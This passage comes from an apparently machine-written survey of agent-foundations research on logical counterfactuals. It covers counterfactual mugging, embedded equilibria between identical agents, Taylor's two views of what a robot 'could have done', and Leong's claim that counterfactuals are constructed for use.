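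The agent also fails at counterfactual mugging, in which a coin toss determines whether a predictor asks the agent for money or offers it a larger sum. The predictor pays out only if the agent would have handed over the money had the coin landed the other way. An agent that could commit before the toss would agree to pay, but Stiennon's agent refuses once it has seen the result.

### Stating how the agents are related

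Another approach is to write the counterfactuals into the description of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does this for games. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player would gain by deviating. The usual version, Nash equilibrium, holds the other players' policies fixed when one player considers a deviation. An embedded equilibrium allows them to change, in four steps:

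1. The theorist lists the combinations of policies that are possible, given how the agents are related, and assigns each a probability.
2. For an action that an agent sometimes takes, its expectations come from the actual policies.
3. For an action it never takes, they come from the theorist's probabilities, conditional on that action.
4. The actual policies form an embedded equilibrium if they are on the list and each is the best choice given these expectations.

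The paper's example is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two agents who always act alike. Suppose both in fact cooperate. Defection then has probability zero. To condition on it, we first mix in a little of the theorist's distribution, so that both agents cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ. Then

P(the other defects | I defect) = δ / δ = 1

for every positive δ, so the answer is still 1 as δ shrinks to zero. With the payoffs from the earlier game against a copy, an agent that considers defecting expects $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is not an embedded equilibrium under the same rule, because an agent that considered cooperating would expect the other to cooperate too.

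The result depends on the theorist's rule. Let c be the probability, under that rule, that the other agent would still cooperate if this one defected. Defecting is then worth c × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so with these payoffs cooperation is an equilibrium only if c is at most 0.999. If the other agent's policy stays fixed, c is 1 and cooperation is not an equilibrium. The definition gives no way to find out which value of c is right.

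#### Can agents learn the relation?

The paper also describes two identical agents that play repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round and gives a prior probability α to the other being its copy. Otherwise, it thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would defect in every round so far if its opponent did too. After a run of mutual defection, an agent that supposes it will now cooperate gives the other a probability of being its copy of

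α / (α + (1 − α)m)

In the paper's example, the agents start to cooperate once this exceeds one half, and they never stop. If α = 0.2, they start when m falls below 0.25. If m never falls that far, because too many policies in the pool always defect, the agents defect forever.

The agents can learn that they act alike because they observe each other's actual moves. They never observe what would have followed from the move they did not make, so their beliefs about that have to come from their priors. The problem is worse when they must also learn the payoffs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that any deterministic policies can then form a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. An agent may believe that any change of policy would be catastrophic, and therefore never test that belief. The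 rich trader kept the agent from taking the $10 bill in the same way.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor argues that agents don't need logical counterfactuals. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and takes action X. When it later runs A on the same observations, it necessarily gets X. Taylor offers two ways to make sense of the robot's claim that it could have taken a different action, Y, without a world in which A outputs Y.

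#### No fact about what would have happened

On the first view, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary implications such as "if I take Y, I get $10". Once it knows that it takes X, every implication that begins "if I take Y" is trivially true and therefore useless, but the robot has already decided by then.

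Taylor acknowledges the difficulty that the implications depend on who is reasoning. An observer with more computing power may already know that the robot will take X, and then can't use the implications to judge whether Y would have been better. The view also inherits the problem of spurious counterfactuals. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes these to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and describes the limits of this substitution as unsurprising. Taylor thinks nonrealists probably need a rule to take any action they prove they won't take, and concedes that Troll Bridge is then a problem. Demski suggests replacing the implications with conditional probabilities that are treated as basic instead of defined as quotients.

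#### Different source code

Taylor prefers the second view, on which, if the robot had taken Y, its source code would not have been A, so it would have seen different code when it looked. The counterfactual world is consistent because some other program, B, outputs Y there. This view is close to Kocurek's reading of "my algorithm" as whichever algorithm the agent runs. It also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, which relies on A's output being fixed. The drawback is that the code the robot saw earlier depends on what it does later.

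Demski replies that this only moves the problem, since B may conflict with how the programmers wrote the robot. Taylor accepts that the programmers would have acted differently too, and that these differences must eventually trace back to different laws, starting conditions or chance events.

Demski's more serious objection is that the worlds in which the agent chooses differently may also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has taken the $10 bill many times and considers taking the $5. A program that takes the $5 after such a history might be likely only in strange worlds, where the same choice might pay $100. The agent would then take the $5 because of a payoff it can't get. Taylor answers that it is stranger still to imagine a perfect optimiser choosing the worse bill. Even if so, that doesn't explain why the agent should use the strange world's payoffs to choose in this one. Taylor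 expects the approach to share much with evidential decision theory, which has similar trouble with the agent that acts well only when cosmic rays hit it.

One could reduce this problem by choosing a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of the view. But it brings back the optimal construction, with programs ranked by how little they differ from A. It also leaves open what else changes with the program, such as whether an alien that happens to run A would choose differently too.

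### Counterfactuals constructed for use

Chris Leong holds that we construct counterfactuals because they are useful, and that they are not part of the world. Leong asks why agents don't construct crazy ones, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a blog post. The natural answer, that an agent with crazy counterfactuals would do worse, already relies on counterfactuals, because we have to imagine several possible worlds and compare how different agents would fare in them. An agent that considers a certain set of worlds possible will usually conclude that agents who use the same set decide best.

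Leong accepts this circularity. He thinks we need some notion of possibility to start reasoning, but can revise it later, as physicists revised their ideas of space and time after Einstein. A commenter objects that circular arguments are easy to make, and that nobody would accept "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000". The commenter also denies that an agent must favour its own set of worlds, because it can defer to an expert who knows more about what is possible. This is a good reply when the expert knows more facts, but two agents who agree on all the facts can still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

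Others doubt that there is much to explain. One commenter describes a counterfactual as a model's output for an input that nobody observed, which makes it almost the same as a prediction. Leong answers that predictive models need counterfactuals too. Another commenter distinguishes the counterfactuals used in conversation from those used to make decisions. Conversational ones, such as "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy", follow loose conventions that help people communicate, and someone can adopt those conventions without using them to make decisions. Leong agrees with most of this but thinks that both kinds come from the same intuitions. He also admits that he struggles to see how to turn his view into a concrete theory.

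Stiennon's agent is a concrete example of counterfactuals constructed for use, and it has the circularity Leong describes. To score a way of matching observations, the agent must work out what it would earn by using that matching, which is itself a counterfactual. It can do this because Stiennon specified in advance which matchings it may consider and how its choices follow from each.
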